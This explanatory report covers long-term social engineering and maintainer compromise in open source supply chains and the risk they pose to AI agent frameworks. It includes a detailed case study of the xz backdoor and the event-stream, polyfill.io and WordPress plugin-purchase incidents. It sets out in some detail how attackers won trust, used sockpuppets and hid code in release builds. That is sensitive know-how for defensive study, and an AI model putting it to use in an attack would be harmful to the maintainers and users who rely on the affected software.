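# Maintainer Compromise and Long-Term Social Engineering in Open Source Agent Frameworks

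## How open source projects decide who may change and publish code

Open source software has source code that anyone may read, copy, change and share under a public licence. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of commercial software contains open source components. The people who write these components are often few and unpaid. The ones who decide which changes enter a project, or who publish its releases, are its maintainers.

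Maintainer compromise is an attack in which an outsider gains a maintainer's power and uses it against the people who install the software. The outsider may steal a password in an afternoon, or deceive the maintainers for months or years until they grant that power. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, reviewed 183 scientific works along with incident reports and counted 107 ways to get malicious code into an open source package. Some involve a new package or a name that resembles a familiar one. Maintainer compromise is harder for users to notice because it affects the real package, which they already trust. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build AI systems that use tools and run code, reach users through the same channels as other open source packages.

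### From proposal to merged change

A developer who finds a bug in a package can propose a fix but can't yet make the change. The source code sits in a repository, a shared store that holds the files and the history of every change to them. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. The developer copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a public proposal that shows exactly which lines would change.

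Some projects have recently restricted who may propose changes. With AI coding agents, maintainers can often write a fix faster than they can review a stranger's. According to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), some projects have closed public pull requests altogether, and others accept them by invitation. Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts them only from contributors who have been vouched for. Requiring an invitation or a vouch means deciding whom to trust before anyone has seen much of the newcomer's work.

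In code review, a maintainer reads an open pull request and then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 security experts, who rated code review the most useful of 33 safeguards, at 4.6 out of 5. However, GitHub blocks unreviewed changes only if a project has turned on a rule requiring review, and by default that rule does not apply to people with admin permissions, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Other optional settings cancel an approval when the contributor later adds code, or require approval from someone other than the last person to add code.

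To measure how much code is reviewed in practice, Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and traced the code in their ten latest updates back to the repository. In 52.5% of cases, reviewers had looked at only part of the update. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update in the sample. The figures are four years old and cover popular packages in general, so they are a baseline rather than a measure of any particular agent framework.

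Merging makes the proposal part of the project's official code. Developers call the permission to change that code directly "commit rights", after "commit", the word for a single recorded change. On GitHub, commit rights start with the "write" role, which also grants several other powers. The table is based on GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*.

| Action | Lowest role that allows it |
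|---|---|
| Comment on a proposal or submit a review | Read |
| Label, close and reopen proposals | Triage |
| Give an approval that counts toward a required review | Write |
| Merge a proposal | Write |
| Edit the automated build and its stored secrets | Write |
| Create a release on GitHub | Write |
| Push changes straight to a protected branch | Maintain |
| Merge into a protected branch with no approving review | Admin |
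| Add or remove people | Admin |

Each project decides for itself who gets these roles. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*, a handbook for maintainers, describes some projects that give commit rights to everyone who has contributed, and larger ones that tend to wait until a person has shown commitment. In many small projects, one founder has the final word because there are only one or two maintainers. The Apache Foundation's projects give a formal vote to people whose contributions have earned it. Node.js and Rust give most influence to whoever is doing the most work now, and settle disputes by seeking consensus. Any stranger, including a patient attacker, can gain authority in projects that award it for work.

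Few projects write their rules down in an obvious place. Oliveira and colleagues searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects, the 1,000 most-starred under each of eight licences, for a file with "governance" in its name. Of the 72 projects that had one, only 54 had put any content in it. The search would miss any rules that projects keep in other files. In the documents they found, projects often gave the same title different duties and used different titles for nearly the same job. An outsider therefore can't tell much from the title "maintainer" about what someone can do in a project.

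### From merged change to published release

Most users download a release artifact, a file made from the source code for distribution, rather than the repository itself. The process of making this file, called the build, may involve compiling the code, bundling many files into one, or generating new ones. Some maintainers run the build on their own computers. Others use an automated build system, a hosted machine that follows a script in the repository and often stores the credentials for uploading the artifact.

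Control of the build therefore brings a lot of power. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 developers in 2021, and only 64% knew that attackers can inject code during the build, the lowest share for any of the main kinds of attack. An attacker may not need a role in the project to do this. Some projects' build systems ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's own privileges. In June 2026, GitHub changed a default setting to prevent the most common form of this misconfiguration.

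The finished artifact goes to a package registry, a public service from which installers download packages. Python developers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript developers use npm, which GitHub runs. Permission to upload a new release there is called a publishing right. PyPI's *Common questions* describes two roles with this right. An Owner can upload releases, add other people and delete the project. A "Maintainer", in PyPI's narrower sense, can upload releases but cannot add people or delete the project. People usually upload with a token, a long secret string that replaces a password. PyPI requires a second proof of identity for website logins, but an upload needs only the token, and one token can cover every project in an account.

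Commit rights and publishing rights are separate because they are managed on different services, such as GitHub and PyPI. Someone removed from a project on GitHub can still publish to PyPI until an Owner there removes them too. A person with only publishing rights can upload a release that no reviewer has seen and that matches nothing in the repository. Someone with only commit rights must normally wait for a colleague to publish, but if the project publishes automatically, anyone who can edit the build script can influence what the build uploads.

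Even when maintainers are honest, the published package often differs from the source code. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines from the source that developers submit. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build the package themselves and upload the finished file, so the registry has no authoritative record of how they made it (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility is Not Enough*). Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of the updates they analysed contained at least one file with no counterpart in the repository. Some of these files were generated by a program, and others were included by accident. According to *No Snake Oil* (2026), earlier work on PyPI also concluded that differences are common and not necessarily malicious.

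Solarin and colleagues tested whether an outsider could confirm that a published package matches its public source code. Their system took 34,005 packages from four registries, tried to identify the source commit behind each release, rebuilt the package from that commit and compared the result with the published file. It counted a match when the files were identical, or when they differed only in packaging details or in a short list of items that do not affect what the code does. Depending on the registry, 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched. The main obstacle was finding the right source commit, and between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages in the registries had no valid link to a repository. Most of the remaining mismatches came from causes such as unrecorded versions of build tools. A mismatch is thus weak evidence of tampering, so reviewers of the public source code have no easy way to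 know that users are running the same code.

### On the user's machine

When a user installs a package with one command, the installer also fetches the packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on. The total may reach dozens or hundreds, each with its own maintainers, so a user who chose one package is trusting the maintainers of all of them.

Much of this code can run before the user does anything with it. Until recently, npm by default ran small scripts that came with each dependency during installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's type of computer, but they run with the user's own permissions. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced an end to this default, and version 12 came out in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm now blocks any of these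 scripts that the user hasn't approved. Earlier versions still run them unless the user has turned them off.

Python has a similar weakness. Its standard installer, pip, runs a package's own build code when it installs from source files rather than from a prebuilt package. An installed package can also include a startup file, whose instructions Python runs every time it starts, even if the user's program never uses the package. Python's *site* documentation describes a more orderly format for these files, new in version 3.15, and a plan to ignore instructions in the old format from version 3.18. For now, Python runs both. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop either kind of startup file, or code that runs when a program loads the package.

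### What agent frameworks add

An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, is a software library for building AI systems that call tools, run code and act over many steps. The framework sends a request to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is done.

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order in a database, issues a refund through a payment service and writes a reply. To do this, it needs a key for the language model provider, a password for the database, and access tokens for the mailbox and the payment service. An agent that writes software can typically also reach a GitHub token and cloud credentials. Programs usually hold such secrets in memory or in settings that any code in the same program can read.

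Malicious code in a release of the framework, or of any package that installs along with it, would therefore run where the keys are stored. Someone who tampers with a date-formatting library might reach a machine with nothing worth stealing, which is much less likely if the machine runs an agent. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that one criminal group, active in the hijackings of early 2026, tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of its victims' networks. Some victims are maintainers, and attackers use the publishing credentials they find to spread malicious code to more packages.

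### Three ways to gain a maintainer's power

In a long con, an attacker earns a project's trust over months or years to abuse it later. The attacker fixes bugs, answers questions and waits for a promotion. Maintainers may not know their collaborators' real names, and Ladisa and colleagues note that even anonymous accounts gain trust through steady, good contributions. The attacker may also use sockpuppets (false identities that make one person look like several) to pressure a tired maintainer into accepting help.

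An attacker who becomes a maintainer leaves a long public record, almost all of it harmless. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the 2024 xz backdoor over more than two years, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that only eight commits contained malicious code. Login security does not help, because the account belongs to the attacker and the project knowingly granted its rights. The defences that matter are an independent second reviewer, limits on what any one maintainer can do alone, and a comparison of each release with its source. Two-person review can still fail if one attacker controls both accounts.

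In an account takeover, the attacker gains a real maintainer's account, session or publishing token. Attackers often get these by deception, but the maintainer has not agreed to give them access. When attackers tricked a maintainer of axios, a very widely used npm package, in March 2026, the malicious versions were removed from the registry within three hours. Such takeovers are typically short because the real maintainer is still there to object.

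Credential theft leaves sudden traces: a new token, a changed email address, a release with no matching change in the repository. Only the registry can see much of this evidence. Public records do not distinguish an upload by token from one by a logged-in person, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026). An attacker can also keep access after the first malicious release is discovered. Until the summer of 2026, an attacker with a leaked bypass-2FA granular access token for npm could take over the account, create more tokens and add a new maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Stronger logins, credentials that expire quickly, human approval before publication and delays after account changes all help protect against theft. Since June 2026, npm has frozen the most influential accounts for 72 hours after a change of email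 address, which gives the real owner time to step in.

A maintainer who wants to stop can give or sell the project to someone else. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) treats this as a separate route from account takeover, in which an attacker offers to maintain a popular package that its author has abandoned. The new owner has the right to publish without first contributing for a long time. A package name can also change hands without the old and new owners meeting. PyPI accepts requests to transfer abandoned names, and when an owner deletes a project, anyone can register its name.

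When a project changes hands, the only trace may be a new name on the list of owners. If the owner sells the project privately by handing over the existing account, there might not be even that. Two-factor login and expiring tokens secure an account for whoever holds it, including a buyer. Users would need to know that the owner has changed before they install the next release, and maintainers who want to leave would need somewhere safe to transfer their projects.

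## Case report: the xz backdoor

The best-documented long-term social engineering attack in open source targeted XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools. Nearly every Linux system includes it because package installers and the Linux kernel use its format. Lasse Collin maintained the project as a hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 they published a release containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a database developer, found it about five weeks later.

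### From first patch to co-maintainer

Much of the story is on the project's public mailing list, which Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, used to assemble *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. The patches over the next months still look harmless in hindsight. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis on Kaspersky's Securelist site, reports that Jia Tan's GitHub account dates from January 2021 and that its user wrote over 500 patches across several projects.

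In late April 2022, a person signing as Jigar Kumar complained on the list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. Collin had already merged four others. On 19 May, someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping privately and might take on a bigger role.

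The messages grew harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered on 8 June: "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited". He gave long-term mental health issues as the main reason and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project. On 21 June, Ens suggested that Collin hand over either the main version or the Java one. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already" and said that a change was in progress.

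Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but the order of the messages leaves some doubt about how much it mattered. Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before Kumar or Ens called for a new maintainer, and he and Jia Tan were already working together in private messages that outside researchers have not seen. The complaints may have hurried a decision that Collin was making anyway.

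Jia Tan then gained control of the project piece by piece, over more than a year. These are the steps in Cox's timeline.

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's organisation on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the project's address for bug reports |
| By 30 December 2022 | Commit rights |
| 18 March 2023 | Release duties, starting with version 5.4.2 |
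| 20 March 2023 | Reports from Google's automated testing service |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Accounts differ on some details. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Piotr Przymus and Thomas Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022 and say that Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation, which would have made Jia Tan its owner.

According to Collin's page about the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Jia Tan could access only what GitHub hosted, including the web page. Collin kept control of the older website and a personal copy of the repository. Each of the two signed the release files they built, so the signatures show that Jia Tan made the malicious ones.

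### How a compression library reached remote login

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of the malicious material to the public repository, where it did nothing on its own. The next day they published version 5.6.0. When Freund (2024) disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he explained that the code that activated the material was only in the release files Jia Tan had built and uploaded. The downloads that GitHub generates directly from the repository for each release lacked this code.

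The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers over a network. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modification used a systemd library that loaded liblzma, the part of xz that other programs use. Code from xz therefore ran inside OpenSSH on those systems, with OpenSSH's privileges. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not make this modification, so xz code could not reach OpenSSH this way on those systems.

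Once active, the backdoor interfered with how OpenSSH checks a visitor's key. Anyone who held one particular secret key could run commands on the machine without logging in. Other visitors could still log in, but more slowly. The malicious code installed itself only in packages for Debian, Red Hat and related systems on x86-64 processors.

Users of these systems usually get xz from their distribution, which moves new software through development and testing versions before adding it to the stable version that most servers run. Debian took 5.6.0 into its development version on 26 February and its testing version on 5 March. Fedora shipped the backdoor in its development version and in the beta of Fedora 40. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora packager on 27 February to ask for the update. Jia Tan published a second malicious version, 5.6.1, on 9 March, and Debian adopted it on 27 March.

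### Discovery

Freund is a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database. Over some weeks, he had noticed that remote logins on Debian test machines used too much processor time and that a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting some in liblzma. In one comparison he later published, a rejected login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the infected library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected a fault in Debian's own package, then traced the cause to the original project's release.

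On 28 March Freund alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributions' security teams. Debian went back to an older version the same day, and Freund published his findings on 29 March. By then the first malicious version had been public for 34 days, so a cooldown of a week or two would have ended well before the warning. Few distributions had adopted either malicious version, and those that had offered it mostly in pre-release systems. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports no known evidence that the attackers ever used the backdoor, and Przymus and Durieux found none either.

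### What is documented and what people have inferred

The emails, changes and release signatures are on record, and it takes only a short inference to conclude that Jia Tan acted deliberately. Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists.

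The evidence that Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets is circumstantial. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses never appear elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* examined accounts on Proton Mail, an email service that gives each address a dated encryption key. The keys were created on the day of the users' first messages to the list or a few days before. Users can generate a new key for an old address, so a recent key does not prove that an account is recent. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern fits networks of false accounts but might be coincidence.

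In March 2024, Debian received requests to adopt version 5.6.1 from a second group of unfamiliar names. One of them, Hans Jansen, had been used in 2023 to contribute a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether that feature began as an honest improvement. The case for coordination is stronger here because the same name was used to contribute a necessary component and then to promote the infected release, but this does not establish how many people were involved.

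Securelist gives three possible explanations: a small team worked on the project for about three years, one person ran all the identities, or a team manipulated a genuine contributor in early 2024 and the 2022 complaints were a coincidence. It is hard to see why a genuine contributor would have gone along with this, but no published evidence rules it out. Securelist also notes that Jia Tan made the malicious changes at hours unusual for that account. A second person may have been using it, a team may have been working outside its normal pattern, or Jia Tan may have been in a hurry.

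The belief that a government was responsible rests on the patience, skill and cost of the operation. Lins and colleagues speculate that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind it, which could mean an intelligence agency or a well-financed criminal group. The more specific clues have proved weak. Each commit records a time zone, and Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Jia Tan's commits in the zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which includes China and the Philippines. Another 14 were in zones two or three hours ahead, which led to speculation that Jia Tan really lived further west.

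Nossum (2024) replied in the same discussion that Collin had already hinted at the reason, ordinary editing by a maintainer. Two days after the original post, Colomar withdrew the clue as "a red herring". Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits in a way that copied Collin's time stamps, including the Finnish time zone. The main pattern is also weak evidence, because anyone can set a computer's clock to another time zone. In *Half a Second*, a book-length account last updated in July 2026, Mastronardi (2026) reports that nobody has identified the operator and argues that perhaps nobody ever will.

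### What the repository's event data added

Most early accounts relied on selected emails and commits. Przymus and Durieux instead collected all the public records they could find: 1,020 commits, 2,944 logged actions on GitHub, such as comments and reviews, and 307 mailing list messages. They used a program to sort more than 91,000 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations, and labelled the messages and reviews by hand. They also checked 62 email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts.

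The largest share of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translation, which need little knowledge of the code and attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan concentrated on code in 2022 and on maintenance in 2023, including automated builds, releases and users' questions, then returned to code early in 2024. Jia Tan gradually took over most of Collin's duties. Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024, a month earlier than Cox does.

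After Collin accepted Jia Tan's first patch, eight new people joined a mailing list that had previously had 29 active members, and six of the eight were never active in any other period. Real activity was also rising, and Collin thanked contributors in 65 commits during this phase, compared with a median of 16 in previous years. Because the list was getting busier, complaints from a few unfamiliar names may not have seemed strange.

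Przymus and Durieux tested statistically whether several accounts were working together. They found other accounts with short, narrowly focused bursts of activity but no direct links between them. They had no access to private messages or the full history of the project's chat channel, and they acknowledge that knowing the outcome can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Their study is good evidence of what Jia Tan did, but much weaker evidence of who else took part. They found no reliable way to distinguish Jia Tan's conduct before the attack from that of an enthusiastic newcomer.

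### Which safeguards could have caught it

Building from the repository would have stopped this version of the attack, because the repository did not contain the activating code. Collin writes that the malicious files are harmless without it. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm. Few distributions worked that way for important packages. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the source archive that the hosting platform generates automatically, and for nine the researchers could not determine where the code came from. The rest used separately prepared archives or other distribution channels.

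An independent rebuild helps only if it starts from clean source files. Rebuilding xz from Jia Tan's release files would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing those files with the repository would have revealed the extra code, but a reviewer would have had to pick it out from the generated build files that C projects routinely added to their releases.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes using a sandbox, a restricted environment, to separate the stages of a build so that files meant for one stage cannot influence another. This would block the xz attack, which needed material supplied as test data to end up in the compiled library. The defence is attractive for attacks of this type because it does not require anyone to recognise malicious code.

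xz did not require a second reviewer, so once Jia Tan had commit rights, they could merge changes alone. They also built and signed releases alone. It is doubtful that review would have worked. In November 2021, another project, libarchive, merged a change by Jia Tan that replaced a function with a less safe one, and the reviewers did not notice a problem. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether that change was related to the later attack. In February 2024, a small error that disabled a security feature entered xz with Collin listed as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error but notes that Jia Tan could have forged the entry. Review would also have needed to cover the release files, which even a careful reviewer of every commit would not have seen.

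Jia Tan had some control over xz's automated testing. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, feeds large numbers of generated inputs to open source programs to find crashes. In July 2023 Jia Tan asked it to leave out the feature that the backdoor would later use, and gave a plausible technical reason. The service's automation marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz, so Google was in effect relying on Collin's trust in Jia Tan. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts OSS-Fuzz tests.

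Leaving the feature in would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because ordinary tests of this type look for crashes rather than hidden functions, as *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) points out. The paper introduces Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and flags a change if the new version starts making an unusual combination of requests to the operating system. In ten-minute runs, Lily caught planted backdoors 90% of the time in single commits and 83% in whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% on harmless releases.

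Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would have stopped three earlier real attacks. The xz backdoor is not one of the three, and it would be hard to catch because it responded only to the holder of a secret key, a check that generated inputs would almost never pass. Kokkonis and colleagues also suggest that the hosting platform should run such tests, because maintainers can often skip tests in their own projects.

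Distribution testing came closest to working as designed. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out, apparently from an ordinary bug in the new feature, and Red Hat's systems showed memory errors from the backdoor itself on 4 March. As testers normally do, the testers relied on the project's maintainers for an explanation. Jia Tan gave them one, along with a new release meant to make the errors go away. On 26 March, a Debian developer objected to an outsider uploading such a large update and asked whether the package's usual maintainer was still active. An account with no other trace online answered that the fix mattered more than a debate about policy, and Debian updated the next day.

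Even so, Linux distributions move packages slowly from development to stable versions, which kept the backdoor off most servers while the symptoms accumulated. PyPI and npm have no comparable stage, so a new release of an agent framework is available to every user as soon as a maintainer uploads it.

Identity checks could have made the operation harder. Debian developers meet new members in person and inspect their documents before accepting their signing keys. Lins and colleagues suggest a digital equivalent for anyone about to become a maintainer, but they warn that attackers can steal or rent identities and that revealing the identities of people who write privacy tools could endanger them. They also recommend paying maintainers, partly because financially secure maintainers cost more to bribe.

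On 5 March 2024, the systemd developers merged a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to cut dependencies. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route into OpenSSH. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attackers knew this and rushed. In a follow-up to Freund's disclosure, Solar Designer (2024) reported that OpenSSH's developers had also written their own way to notify systemd without systemd's library.

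### Clean-up and leftovers

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. Collin reviewed the project's history and published clean releases on 29 May. He left the eight malicious commits in the repository's history because they have no effect without the missing code. A long-standing contributor has become the second maintainer, and Przymus and Durieux found the project more active than before Jia Tan arrived. Collin is writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but has declined to estimate when he will finish it.

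The backdoor did not affect most Python software. According to a notice on Python's discussion forum, *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor*, the standard Python interpreter included xz 5.2.5, which predates Jia Tan's involvement. Most packages with their own copy of the library had taken it from stable distributions. Old versions have security problems, but in this case they happened to protect users.

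Infected copies have lasted much longer in container images, which bundle an operating system and programs for developers to build on. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) reported 12 Debian images with the backdoor still available on Docker Hub, the largest public collection. Including images that other people had built on top of them, the total was more than 35. Binarly, which sells software for finding such code, examined only a small part of Docker Hub and no Fedora or openSUSE images, so the true number may be much higher.

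Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but the maintainers left them in place and replied that users should choose current ones. Any single image poses little danger because an attacker would need the secret key, a network connection to the container and a login service running inside it, which few containers have. The images show that copies of a bad release can remain available after the original is withdrawn.

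### What one discovered case can show

The xz case shows that this kind of attack is possible. One identity, possibly with helpers, spent two years and five months on mostly useful work and got a backdoor into the development versions of several major distributions without stealing a password.

The xz case cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are. Freund noticed the backdoor because it made logins slow and caused errors, and a better-made one might have done neither. A successful operation would leave no case report until someone exposed it, so the public record is missing the cases that would matter most. One known case suggests there have been very few if investigators discover nearly all of them, but about twenty would be unsurprising if they discover one in twenty. Nothing about xz indicates which detection rate is closer to the truth.

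Older incidents do not show how common operations like the xz backdoor are. Kokkonis and colleagues list backdoors in the PHP programming language in 2021 and in two file-transfer programs in 2010 and 2011, but those attackers broke into servers rather than earning anyone's trust. Lins and colleagues advise assuming that comparable operations are active in other software, including closed-source products. This is sensible for planning defences, but they do not present it as a measurement. Better evidence would come from attempts that maintainers recognised and refused. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, reported one in April 2024.

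## Case reports: other attempts to win or buy a maintainer's position

The OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, issued their report on 15 April 2024, seventeen days after Freund disclosed the xz backdoor. The attempt they described had failed. Other attempts between 2018 and 2026 succeeded, and none of those required anything like Jia Tan's two years of useful work. In one case the owner handed over the project in reply to an email, and in the rest the owner sold it.

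### Asking for the role

In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, Ginn and Arasaratnam describe a series of similar emails to an OpenJS council. The sender or senders used different names and overlapping addresses linked to GitHub accounts. They urged the foundation to update one of its popular JavaScript projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no details. They also wanted to become a maintainer of the project, although they had done little work on it. The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff saw a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Ginn and Arasaratnam do not name the three projects or date the emails.

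Ginn and Arasaratnam thought the approach strongly resembled Jia Tan's, and Fortune (2024) reported their warning that xz was probably not a one-off. The next day Jacob Bachmeyer (2024) questioned the comparison on oss-security, the public mailing list where Freund had disclosed the backdoor. Jia Tan sent patches for some time before seeking a bigger role, whereas these senders asked for the role first. Bachmeyer suspected ordinary criminals who had heard about the technique but "do not have the patience that the 'Jia Tan' gang had". Bachmeyer's reading fits the published facts better. The emails are good evidence that people ask for maintainer roles under false pretences, but they do little to establish that there was a second operation like xz.

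In August or early September 2018, someone using the account name right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream, an npm package for processing data piece by piece. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the package had gone two years without a release, yet 3,931 other packages used it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, who had also written more than 400 other packages, had not used event-stream for years, so he gave right9ctrl full publishing rights. Tarr explained in a GitHub discussion, which Node Weekly reproduced: "he emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module".

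According to Snyk's timeline, the attack took only two months. On 5 August, a user calling themselves Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package named flatmap-stream. right9ctrl's first changes to event-stream appeared on 4 September, and five days later a new release of event-stream added flatmap-stream as a dependency. On 5 October, a new version of flatmap-stream included malicious code, and people who installed that release of event-stream then received it too. A reviewer who read only event-stream's own source code would have found nothing wrong.

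The attacker wanted to rob users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the malicious code had no effect on other developers' machines. Inside the wallet app, it collected the keys to accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first replied that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

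Detection was partly luck, as with xz. The malicious code used an outdated function, which caused a warning in another popular tool. A developer reported the warning on 29 October without knowing its cause. On 20 November another user recognised an attack, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after its release. Snyk thinks the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

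Tarr could not withdraw the bad release because he no longer had publishing rights to the package. He had also tried to transfer the GitHub repository to right9ctrl, but the transfer failed. The project therefore still appeared under Tarr's name on GitHub while a stranger controlled what npm users installed.

### Buying the project

Websites used cdn.polyfill.io to load polyfill.js, an open source library that helps older browsers handle modern pages. Each visitor's browser fetched the code from that address, so whoever owned the domain could change what ran on every site that used it, without anyone installing an update. According to Willison (2024), Andrew Betts created the service but never owned the domain and had no influence over its sale.

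In February 2024, a Chinese company bought Polyfill's domain and GitHub account. Betts, the project's creator, publicly urged sites to remove the code at once. On 25 June, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was redirecting some mobile visitors to a sports betting site and that more than 100,000 sites still loaded the code. Sansec also found that someone was quickly removing complaints from the project's GitHub page. The network companies Fastly and Cloudflare offered clean copies to sites that still needed the library.

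The buyer's identity has since become clearer. In May 2025, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Funnull Technology, a Philippines-based company that supplied infrastructure to investment scams. According to the press release, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought a code repository in 2024 and altered it to send visitors to scam and gambling sites. The release does not name polyfill, but the description fits. In March 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Hudson Rock had found, on a North Korean hacker's computer, credentials for both a Funnull management portal and the account that controlled the polyfill domain.

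A larger purchase came to light in April 2026. WordPress is a program for running websites, and its users add features with plugins from a central directory, WordPress.org. A team in India had built more than 30 plugins under the name Essential Plugin, with 400,000 combined installations according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026). After a client forwarded a security notice, Austin Ginder, who runs a hosting company, reconstructed the sale in Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*.

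Revenue had fallen by 35–45% by late 2024, and one of the founders listed the business on Flippa, a marketplace for websites and online companies. A buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum in early 2025. The buyer opened a new WordPress.org account on 12 May, and the first change from that account, on 8 August, contained a backdoor. The backdoor was inactive until 5 April 2026, when it began delivering malicious files that filled websites with spam. WordPress.org closed all 31 of the seller's plugins on 7 April and forced an update the next day. The update disabled the backdoor but did not clean sites that the attacker had already altered.

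Because the backdoor sat idle for eight months, a user could have waited half a year before updating and still installed it, so a cooldown would have helped no more than it would have with xz. Review at the time of sale would have had a better chance of stopping the attack. Ginder points out that WordPress.org does not check transfers of ownership, tell users about them or look more closely at a new owner's first changes.

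According to Ginder, an earlier buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, and used it to spread advertising for payday loans. Wordfence's *9 WordPress Plugins Targeted in Coordinated 4.5-Year Spam Campaign* linked the same spammer to nine plugins, though in some cases site owners had accepted a vaguely worded agreement that allowed the spam.

Participants in a July 2025 government meeting thought it important to identify the people behind the software they use, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). The Essential Plugin sale suggests that this information may not help unless someone is responsible for reviewing it, and no one at WordPress.org was. The listing was public, and so was the buyer's background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling. Flippa also published a case study of the deal in July 2025, weeks before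 the backdoor was added.

### Offering code without asking for a role

Two other cases often appear alongside these, although neither outsider is known to have asked for a maintainer's powers. F-Droid is an open source app store for Android phones. In June 2020, according to *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* (Cimpanu, 2024), a new contributor submitted a change to its search function. Users had often requested one, but the maintainers had not found time for it. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* quotes the discussion. The contributor pressed for a merge for months, and others joined in. One argued that the change did not have to be perfect, only better than what F-Droid had. Hans-Christoph Steiner, a longtime F-Droid developer, replied that search had always been bad and there was time to get it right.

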